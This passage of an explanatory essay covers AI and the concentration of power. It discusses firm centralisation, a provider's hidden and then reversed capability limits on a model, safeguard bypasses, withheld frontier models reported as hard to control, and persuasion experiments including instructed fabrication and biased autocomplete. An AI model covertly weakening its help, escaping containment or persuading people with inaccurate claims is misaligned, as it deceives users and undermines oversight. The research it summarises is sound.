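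This evidence is only suggestive. The cookie shops and Walmart show that central control can work, but chains that tried it and failed are less likely to become famous examples. The retail figures measure how concentrated sales are among firms, while the model is about who owns and controls what inside a firm. A chain of any size can let store managers make decisions or make them centrally. Chains may also have grown for other reasons, such as buying in bulk. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that past trends do not necessarily predict the effects of more powerful AI.

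The link between AI and market concentration is weaker in more recent data. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) estimates AI adoption in each US industry from the share of job advertisements that list AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, sales concentration rose more in industries where this share grew faster. A one-standard-deviation larger increase in the share was associated with a rise of about 30% in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration. Between 2019 and 2025, the corresponding figure was less than 1% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

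They explain this by the fixed cost of adopting AI, which large firms can afford first, allowing them to grow at their rivals' expense. As AI becomes cheaper, smaller firms adopt it too and win back some of the market. In their model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI, and they put the current American figure at about 18%, so concentration should fall from here. The data so far show that the earlier link has faded, but not that concentration has begun to fall. The gap between firms' prices and costs also kept growing faster in industries that took up more AI, so customers may not have benefited from any extra competition.

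### Goldfarb's reply

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the University of Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralise decisions but argues that it could equally decentralise them. He starts with whether AI moves knowledge towards headquarters or away from it. A café franchise's headquarters knows a lot about marketing and supply chains, while much of what local managers do is already in the franchise manual. AI could give a restaurant owner the demand forecasts and customer analysis that only a large company could once afford, and the owner might then not need a headquarters.

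Individuals could also do more of the work that now takes a department. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. He also cites Shopify and Amazon's marketplace, where a platform supplies payments, logistics and analysis while thousands of sellers make their own business decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take Sam Altman's prediction of a one-person, billion-dollar company as a sign of centralisation, since one person would control so much, while Goldfarb takes it as a sign that one person could compete with a corporation.

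In the model, AI that makes a lone manager more capable raises α, but this has a limited effect. With ten cafés and full capacity at headquarters, raising α from 0.3 to 0.8 only moves the threshold for λ from 1.4 to 2.0. Platforms could matter more. If independent cafés can coordinate through shared software, common ownership adds less and λ falls towards 1, where the condition for central ownership can never hold. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that headquarters' knowledge can move out to the cafés, but expect central ownership to keep its advantage where the cafés depend heavily on one another. The disagreement is largely about whether coordination requires common ownership. Amazon's marketplace suggests that it often does not. However, Amazon sets the terms on which its sellers trade, so they have authorship of their own businesses but only access to the platform.

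Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and mobile phones did. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. Inside firms, though, senior leaders are the most likely to use AI regularly. In a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 US employees, a little over 40% of senior leaders used AI frequently by early 2026, roughly twice the share among employees who manage nobody (Makridis, *The Organizational Transmission of AI*). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found signs that AI spreads both from the top down and from the bottom up, with some workers using it at firms that had not adopted it.

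Fast adoption would not settle the question, since wide access can coexist with concentrated control inside a firm too. Goldfarb does not claim that decentralisation is always better, and warns that it would also spread dangerous capabilities. He also questions drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of franchise ownership. His doubt seems justified, since a headquarters that owns ten cafés still buys its flour at market prices, while a planner for the whole economy would have to replace those prices.

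### Who decides after a firm adopts AI?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call for research into whether adopting AI shifts decisions towards the centre of a firm. The closest evidence concerns predictive analytics, which uses data to make forecasts, such as of demand. *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, a 2019 working paper from the US Census Bureau, compared data from 2010 and 2015 on more than 25,000 manufacturing plants. Headquarters tended to decide which data the plants would collect, and this was associated with less delegation of decisions. The result fits the model well, although it is a correlation and the software was much less capable than today's AI.

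Software that lets teams plan and track their own work had the opposite effect. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* followed 3,017 public firms from 2010 to 2019, some of which adopted such tools. After adoption, managers' share of the workforce fell by about 3%. Job advertisements for non-managers mentioned skills suited to working without close supervision 5–7% more. The advertisements are an indirect measure of workers' autonomy, since a firm can ask for independent workers and then overrule them.

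The study explains the difference by whether a technology helps managers supervise more people or reduces how much supervision people need. It also cites 2014 research by Bloom and colleagues, who found that workers had less autonomy in firms with better communication technology, perhaps because they could easily ask the boss. Workers had more autonomy where technology gave them the information directly. AI can have either effect, since the same model could explain a difficult case to the clinic's nurse or send head office a daily list of every nurse who departed from the rules.

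Firms that adopt AI also seem to lose layers of management. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) used the online résumés of 7 million employees to map the hierarchies of more than 3,100 US public firms. These firms had ten layers on average and became flatter after adopting AI. But a flatter company is not necessarily less centralised. If the hospital group dismissed its regional managers, their decisions could pass down to the clinics or up to a system at head office, and the group would have the same number of layers either way.

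Research from 2026 has looked more at who uses AI than at who makes decisions. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), for example, compares ChatGPT use across job functions and levels of seniority in established firms. A better test of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction would record who had the final say over prices, hiring or stock before and after a firm adopted AI, and compare any change with that in similar firms that adopted it later. Existing studies suggest the result will depend on what the firm uses AI for.

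### What efficiency leaves out

Even if the test favoured headquarters, the "surplus" in the model is only the total value that the managers and headquarters produce, and it leaves out everyone else's interests. The parties agree on ownership at the start, so headquarters could in principle compensate the managers for giving up their cafés. The hospital group might likewise pay the two doctors well for their clinic. That agreement would affect the nurse, the receptionist and the patients, who would have no part in it.

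The model also does not allow for bad decisions by headquarters. Suppose each of ten independent clinics has a 10% chance of setting its triage threshold badly. On average one clinic will get it wrong, but the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If a better-informed headquarters instead sets one threshold for all of them, with a 5% chance of error, the average number of clinics with a bad threshold falls by half, to 0.5. But there is a 5% chance that all ten are wrong at once, and no clinic would be using a different threshold that could reveal the mistake.

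Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that efficiency does not settle the political question, and that the danger depends "less on centralization itself than on how power is made accountable". Large firms can lobby more effectively, and those that also run search engines or write news summaries can influence public debate. If AI reduces the rewards of learning, people may also invest less in education, which could weaken the civic skills that democracies rely on. They mention possible remedies, such as citizens' assemblies and rights over data, without endorsing any.

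The model has no variable for whether people subject to a decision can see the reasons for it, appeal against it or replace those who made it. The hospital group could share records and set common triage rules while publishing its error rates and letting doctors override the system, or it could do so while keeping the error rates secret and disciplining doctors who disagreed. The condition for efficient central ownership could hold in both cases.

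## How do providers control others by what they hide or withhold?

Doctors at a clinic can argue with a triage rule only if they know it exists, but they see only their AI model's answers, while its provider also knows the model's settings. Information control is the power someone gains by deciding what others can see or find out, including about the AI itself. It can shape people's political opinions, and it also affects practical matters, such as whether a model is doing its best for the person using it.

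A provider can gain this power in several ways. It can learn what its customers are working on from their requests. It can change a model's behaviour without telling them. It can reserve its best models for itself or chosen partners, and keep quiet about discoveries made with those models. It can also withdraw the service.

Contracts limit what a provider may do with requests, but the provider can change the terms. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping all requests and answers for 30 days, even for businesses that reached the model through another company's cloud. Anthropic explained in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that some attacks show up only across many requests. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time a person looked at it. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* adds that Anthropic may keep requests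 for up to two years if it flags a violation of its policies, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of Fable as a result. Microsoft has lawyers to read the terms and other models to use, but a clinic with two doctors might not notice the change.

Changes in behaviour are harder to spot, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single bad answer is weak evidence of a change. Suppose a hidden change lowers the share of a programmer's tasks that a model completes from 80% to 70%. The programmer would need to run about 290 tasks before the change and 290 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. The tasks would also have to be of a kind the change affected.

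### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. If a request seemed to concern cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or distillation, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user received a notice.

Anthropic treated one further subject, "frontier LLM development", differently. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind chatbots.) In the original system card, a 319-page safety document, it announced that Fable would deliberately give weaker help with such work and that users would not see this happening. The work included designing AI chips and building the systems that train a model across many computers. Anthropic said it could weaken the help by altering the user's prompt, by adding "steering vectors", which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction,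 or by retraining a small number of the model's weights. Anthropic has since removed this wording, but Willison (2026) preserves it.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could still have received weakened answers to a large share of their requests, roughly 30% if each sent an average number. They probably sent more than average, which would make the share smaller.

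Anthropic's stated reason was safety. In its *System Card* (2026), the company said it was concerned about helping rivals build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", but was unsure how severe this risk was. It also noted that its terms of service already prohibit using Claude to develop competing models, and a heading in the revised card calls the limits "competitive use safeguards". Safety and commercial interest both favoured the restriction, so outsiders could not tell how much each had counted.

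Criticism began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He thought Anthropic was within its rights to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, and asked why it had not done the same for AI research. A hidden limit could also spoil academics' measurements of what models can do without their knowing.

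Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would advance and the imbalance of power would grow. He suggested the opposite rule, under which the leading laboratory would not use its top model for that research but everyone else could. This would remove the suspicion of self-interest, but it would slow the frontier only until a rival caught up and would not address Anthropic's worry about less careful developers.

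Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after the launch, and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right." In a fuller explanation that Willison reproduces, it said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand users probing it. Someone who sees a notice can keep rewording a request until the notice disappears. An invisible safeguard can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests, and Anthropic had wanted to release the model quickly.

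Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts this reasoning in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* but thinks the hidden version was still worse. He argues that hidden limits on 0.03% of requests might leave people worried about 3% of them, and about every odd answer on machine learning. He would prefer a visible downgrade that affected ten times as many requests. The 3% figure is an illustration, but the reaction to the policy suggests he is right that hidden limits make people worry about more requests than the limits affect.

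After the reversal, Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 now answers flagged requests about frontier AI development, and users see a notice. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable receive a refusal with a reason. A spokesperson said the company also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

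The other safeguards stayed broad. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though the same question soon worked normally. Anthropic reported that its classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but in its own run of the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, 20.9% of Fable's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry also fell back, so the clinic would have lost Fable's help far more often than an accountant would.

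Critics learned about the hidden limits from Anthropic's own document, not by testing the model. They could then contest the policy or switch to other companies' models, and public pressure changed the policy in about a day. If a provider had made the same change without publishing it, critics would not have known to do either.

### The government's order to suspend Fable

On 12 June, two days after the reversal, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive gave no specific details of the security concern behind it.

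The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Mythos 5 had returned slightly earlier for a set of US organisations, after government approval on 26 June.

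This withdrawal was obvious to customers, but the order was addressed to Anthropic and they had little opportunity to contest it. They could still use Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. But having several American suppliers protected them less than it might seem. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An organisation running an open-weight model on its own computers would not have lost its service.

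### Who got Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave the model to a limited group of organisations that could use it to secure important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The founding partners included Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division, Apple and Cisco, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. The group later grew to around 200 organisations, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

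Anthropic decided who could join. It looked for organisations that defended or ran critical software, and by June it was consulting the US government as it added partners. It also announced plans to let cybersecurity organisations apply "in a more systematic manner". Access has since widened somewhat. In September Anthropic offered the newer Mythos 5.1 to vetted life scientists, promised a similar programme for cybersecurity, and used the model in a code-scanning product for all its large business customers.

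The safety argument is that a skill that helps defenders find a flaw also helps attackers exploit it, so defenders need time to repair their software first. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The jump in exploitation supports Anthropic's caution, because attackers need working exploits. The unclear gain in finding flaws suggests that defenders outside the programme may have missed less than they feared, because finding flaws is a large part of their work. ITWeb reports that Glasswing uncovered more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, but older models might have found many of them with the same effort.

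Exclusion still put some firms at a disadvantage. A clinic that runs Microsoft's software could benefit from Microsoft's place in the programme without joining it. But a small firm outside the programme that made record-keeping software for clinics would have had to search its code with weaker tools than its largest competitors used. The firm would at least have known about the programme, because Anthropic announced it. It could ask to join, but Anthropic decided whether to admit it.

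The firm also could not easily have found the same capability elsewhere in April. Open-weight models tend to catch up in cyber skills within months, so each such advantage is temporary, but new models can renew it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned in September to release its Astra model broadly while at first limiting its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

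### Models that stay inside the company

Some models do not reach even selected partners. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their company could safely release its strongest models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

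This is a stronger safety reason than the one for Mythos Preview, which mainly concerned misuse by others. If a model may act against its users' instructions, giving it to more users increases the danger. But keeping it inside the company does not remove the danger, as Anthropic acknowledged in its response to Axios. Staff could still give the model access to important systems, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice a problem.

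Internal use can also widen a company's lead. Developers already use their models for programming and research, so a laboratory with a much better private model could improve its next one faster than its competitors. Howard's complaint about Fable applies more strongly to a model kept private, because the Fable policy at least let outsiders use the model for other work. Outsiders also have to plan around technology they cannot examine. A hospital deciding whether to train more radiologists, or a government drafting a law on AI, may be judging AI by models the developers have already surpassed.

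Outsiders learned about these models mainly from employees who spoke to reporters and from what the companies chose to confirm. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports covering all its models at the time, but with a delay. The August 2026 report covered only the period up to 15 July. Anthropic has also promised designated US government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test them before a broad release. That promise is less clearly useful for a model that is never broadly released. Customers also cannot switch to another provider, because nobody sells an equivalent.

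### Weaknesses in the internet's encryption

Providers can also keep their models' discoveries secret. Anthropic published some in July 2026. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers developed with Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages that was meant to withstand future quantum computers. The attack cut the estimated effort needed to break HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and the designers withdrew HAWK from the US standards process the next day. The other targeted a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

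Publication let other people check the work. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can verify an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code, which takes a few hours on a weakened version of the scheme. The AES result, a subtler speed-up, was harder to check. Even a computer-verified proof may need a human expert to confirm that it proves the right thing.

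The companies handled later discoveries very differently. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the public faced no immediate threat and the weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards, encryption methods that the US standards institute NIST has approved to protect against attacks by quantum computers. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*, the companies restricted access to the findings even among their own staff, and withheld their testing methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

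Secrecy is understandable when the encryption is already in use. Banks, hospitals and governments cannot replace theirs quickly, and a published attack could reach criminals before the repairs were finished. HAWK was only a candidate, so its designers could drop it immediately.

The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, and the agency did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The German technology site heise described a request to confine such work to small teams that coordinated closely with the agency, according to a summary in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The joint statement announced no pause, and the companies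 appear to be continuing the research.

They cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, in support of continuing. Her December essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This is a good argument against a pause by American companies alone. It is also a reason not to rely on secrecy for long, since a foreign government or a criminal group could find the same weaknesses and tell no one.

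While the secret lasts, it gives its holders power, because they know how urgently everyone else should act and may have a head start on reading other people's communications. The NSA's involvement makes that head start more worrying for foreigners, because the agency gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems. No public evidence suggests that the companies or the agency have used the findings this way, but outsiders would struggle to detect it if they had.

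The public has some evidence that the discovery is real. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid, and agreed that there was no immediate danger. His confirmation adds some credibility because he works for neither company and serves a different government. But the public still has to trust another official with access to information that they lack. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings rattled markets earlier that week, when less evidence was available.

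People can protect themselves without learning the secret by moving to the post-quantum standards, as the NSA advises. That makes them less dependent than the companies excluded from Glasswing, which had no equally good tool. But they must decide how much to spend and which systems to move first without being able to judge the danger themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, and the critical ones sooner. The clinic will have to wait for its software suppliers to do the same.

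## Can control of AI systems shape what people believe?

People ask AI models about vaccines, taxes and elections, and few of them can check every answer. Control over a model could affect their beliefs in four ways. A provider could instruct the model to argue for a particular view. It could make the model omit information, by choice or because a government demands it. The model could lean one way because of its training, without anyone intending it. If millions of people receive the same answers, their opinions could become more alike, whichever way the answers lean. Deliberate persuasion is the easiest of these to test, because researchers can tell a model to change people's minds and measure how much their views change.

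### How persuasive are chatbots?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes. The models were instructed to argue for one side of an issue, chosen from a list of 707. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 11.8 points towards its side. A month after the first experiment, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

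The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Telling them to focus on information raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The focus on information also reduced accuracy. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model that the researchers told to fabricate evidence made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a side effect of making so many claims.

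Developers have a good deal of influence over how persuasive a model is. Using ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points to persuasiveness, but two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. The share of inaccurate claims was also about 12.5 percentage points higher in the newer, more persuasive version. An update can evidently make a model more persuasive and less accurate, whether or not the developer intends it.

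Smaller groups can also make AI models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used about 56,000 conversations to train a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. A small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, then drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The technique weakens large providers' control over persuasion, but it also helps propagandists.

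A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled humans, analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Speed appears to explain most of the gap. The AI sent replies of 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to a human pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

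Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to give Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group gave, while professional fundraisers persuaded people to give 7 pence more. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

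Opinions about candidates are harder to change than opinions about policies, at least in the United States. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, in a study reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2–3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), which puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point.

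Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 points after a pro-Harris conversation, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after a pro-Trump one. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. Effects in Poland were also larger than in the United States. The samples included 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, according to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now.

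### Who resists, and who gets corrected?

People do not accept everything a chatbot tells them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic views that most economists reject. Some respondents first read that the chatbot might be biased against their party, and some of these also saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from the opposing party. These warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), conservatives who talked to a chatbot that argued for lower spending often changed the subject to immigration or distrust of government, while moderates were more likely to be persuaded.

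Conversation itself may matter less than the British experiments suggest. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments had a similar result for tailoring, but they found that a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word text. That result is hard to dismiss because the sample was very large, although the size of the advantage may depend on the issue and the country.

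Persuasive chatbots can correct false beliefs as well as spread them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite one experiment in which chatbots durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories and another in which they talked people into such beliefs. In their own study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up. People's own judgment therefore offers little protection against a persuasive model that misleads them, and the accuracy of its claims depends mainly on the people who build and run it.

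### Suggestions while you write

Autocomplete is harder to recognise as a source of arguments than a chatbot that argues, because it puts words into a text that the user is writing. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased writing assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant.

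*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments, published in Science Advances in 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some of them with autocomplete suggestions that favoured it. The suggestions moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, or about 12% of its range. A good chatbot has roughly the same effect when it argues openly, though the questions and scales differ. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words.

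The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their views also moved towards the assistant's, and most users thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so they do not show whether the change lasts or builds up with daily use.

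*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that people who write with AI suggestions spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on evaluating and extending the suggested ones. A warning about bias does not supply the ideas they would otherwise have come up with themselves.

Warnings have worked in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that warnings reduced the influence of a faulty AI on people judging whether tissue samples showed a disease. Those people could count the dark and light cells themselves. A warning may help more when users can check for a right answer, or can see that the AI is taking a side, as in the ChatGPT experiment on economics. A doctor at the clinic who drafts notes with autocomplete often could do neither.

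### Leaving things out

A model can change people's opinions by choosing which true statements to make. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated topics. Some pages included an AI summary, which could stress benefits or harms. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its position than people who saw none. Summaries at the top of the page affected attitudes more than those in the middle, but did not have a stronger effect on intentions or policy preferences. A search company chooses both what its summaries emphasize and where they appear on the page.

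In the Canadian election experiment, chatbots arguing for Poilievre raised his share of the vote by 7.2 points when they were free to use facts, but by only 2.5 points when they were instructed to avoid them. The restriction made no significant difference for chatbots arguing for Carney. A provider that quietly allowed evidence for one candidate and discouraged it for the other could therefore shift votes toward the first while its model appeared willing to argue for both.

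A provider could also refuse to help one side altogether. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that suppliers would gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access. If every provider refused to help one campaign and it hired champion debaters instead, it would still give up about 4.6 points in each conversation and get through far fewer conversations. The campaign can go to a competitor while providers disagree about what to refuse, or it can run an open-weight model. Neither option would be easy if a government required every provider in the country to refuse and banned the alternatives.

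Omissions are harder to notice than arguments. Users can look up a claim they doubt, but they won't know to look up an objection they have never heard of. Comparing answers from several models helps only if at least one of them includes what the others left out.

### Slants that nobody chose

Sometimes all the models lean the same way. Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to stick to the truth whichever candidate they supported, but those that supported Trump made much less accurate claims than those that supported Harris. An AI model from Perplexity checked the claims. To test it for bias, the researchers showed 80 of its verdicts to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, and their average rating agreed with every verdict.

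The researchers then had 12 other models write opening replies to 400 of the participants, and found a similar gap. The models came from competing companies in several countries and included DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Grok. Vargiu and Nai suggest that such models may contain more information that is useful to one side than to the other. One candidate's case may also have had more accurate material to support it. Whatever the cause, switching providers probably would not have given a voter a more reliable account of Trump's policies.

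People can pick up an AI's bias without anyone trying to persuade them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer about 33% of the time when the AI's differed, and 0.3% of the time when it matched. People would presumably give up a political opinion less readily, since most care much more about politics than about such faces. The result is more relevant to questions on which people have no firm view, such as whether a minor symptom needs a doctor.

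### Does everyone get the same answer?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, and that this could harm human creativity in the long run. In its best-known example, models write metaphors about time, and their answers fall into two groups.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the evidence and left open whether the hivemind is real. They found many more than two kinds of metaphor. They also objected that the original research compared the similarity of answers to one request with that of answers to unrelated requests. Two metaphors about time, even by very original poets, will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more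 varied.

Derek Levine has the opposite worry, arguing in an Asia Times opinion piece that AI gives different people different answers to the same question, leaving each person in a private "information world". Traditional media at least sent everyone the same message. He proposes competition between AI systems, along with more transparency and better education. Competition would help if the systems differed in the right ways. Variety in their metaphors about time, for example, would not help a voter if they all made the same mistake about a policy.

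### From an experiment to an electorate

The effect of a persuasion campaign on a whole population is roughly

effect per person × share of people exposed × share of the effect that persists.

The experiments provide the first and last numbers but not the second, so the table assumes that 10% of people have one persuasive conversation. It also shows the result if everyone does. For Canada, it uses the American finding that about a third of the effect lasts for a month.

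| Outcome | Immediate effect (points) | Share that persists | Lasting effect, 10% exposed | Lasting effect, all exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Harris, US | 2.1 | 1/3 after a month | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| Vote for Poilievre, Canada | 7.2 | 1/3 after a month | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| Views on policy, UK | 12.9 | 15% after 5–10 months | 0.19 | 1.9 |

The first row amounts to seven extra votes in every 10,000, enough to decide only a very close election. If the conversations took place on polling day, before their effect could fade, the figure would be 21. Ten per cent is probably too high for long political arguments with a chatbot. The researchers paid their participants, and Vargiu and Nai note that people outside an experiment can avoid a persuasive AI or hear competing messages. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) add that the number of people a message reaches usually varies far more than its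 persuasiveness, so a mediocre message that reaches many people can matter more than a brilliant one that reaches few.

But people choose to debate politics with a chatbot, whereas they see search summaries and suggested phrases in emails without asking for them, so exposure to these could be far above 10%. The calculation is impossible for writing assistants because we do not know how long their effects last. It also counts only one conversation per person, while many people use the same assistant every day. Repeated use might sustain the effect or make it grow, or people might learn to ignore it.

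Competition between providers considerably reduces the effect. Suppose one provider's chatbot talks to 6% of American voters and pushes them towards Harris, while an equally persuasive rival talks to another 4% and pushes them towards Trump. Most of the effect would cancel out, and Harris would gain about 0.014 points, as much as if a single pro-Harris chatbot had talked to 2% of voters. If one provider reached the whole 10%, she would gain 0.07 points, five times as much, with the same technology and number of conversations.

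### Epistemic domination

Some researchers worry more about a society's ability to reason than about any one vote. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Epistemic Risks* that AI threatens humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs. Several of the paper's 30 authors ran the persuasion experiments.

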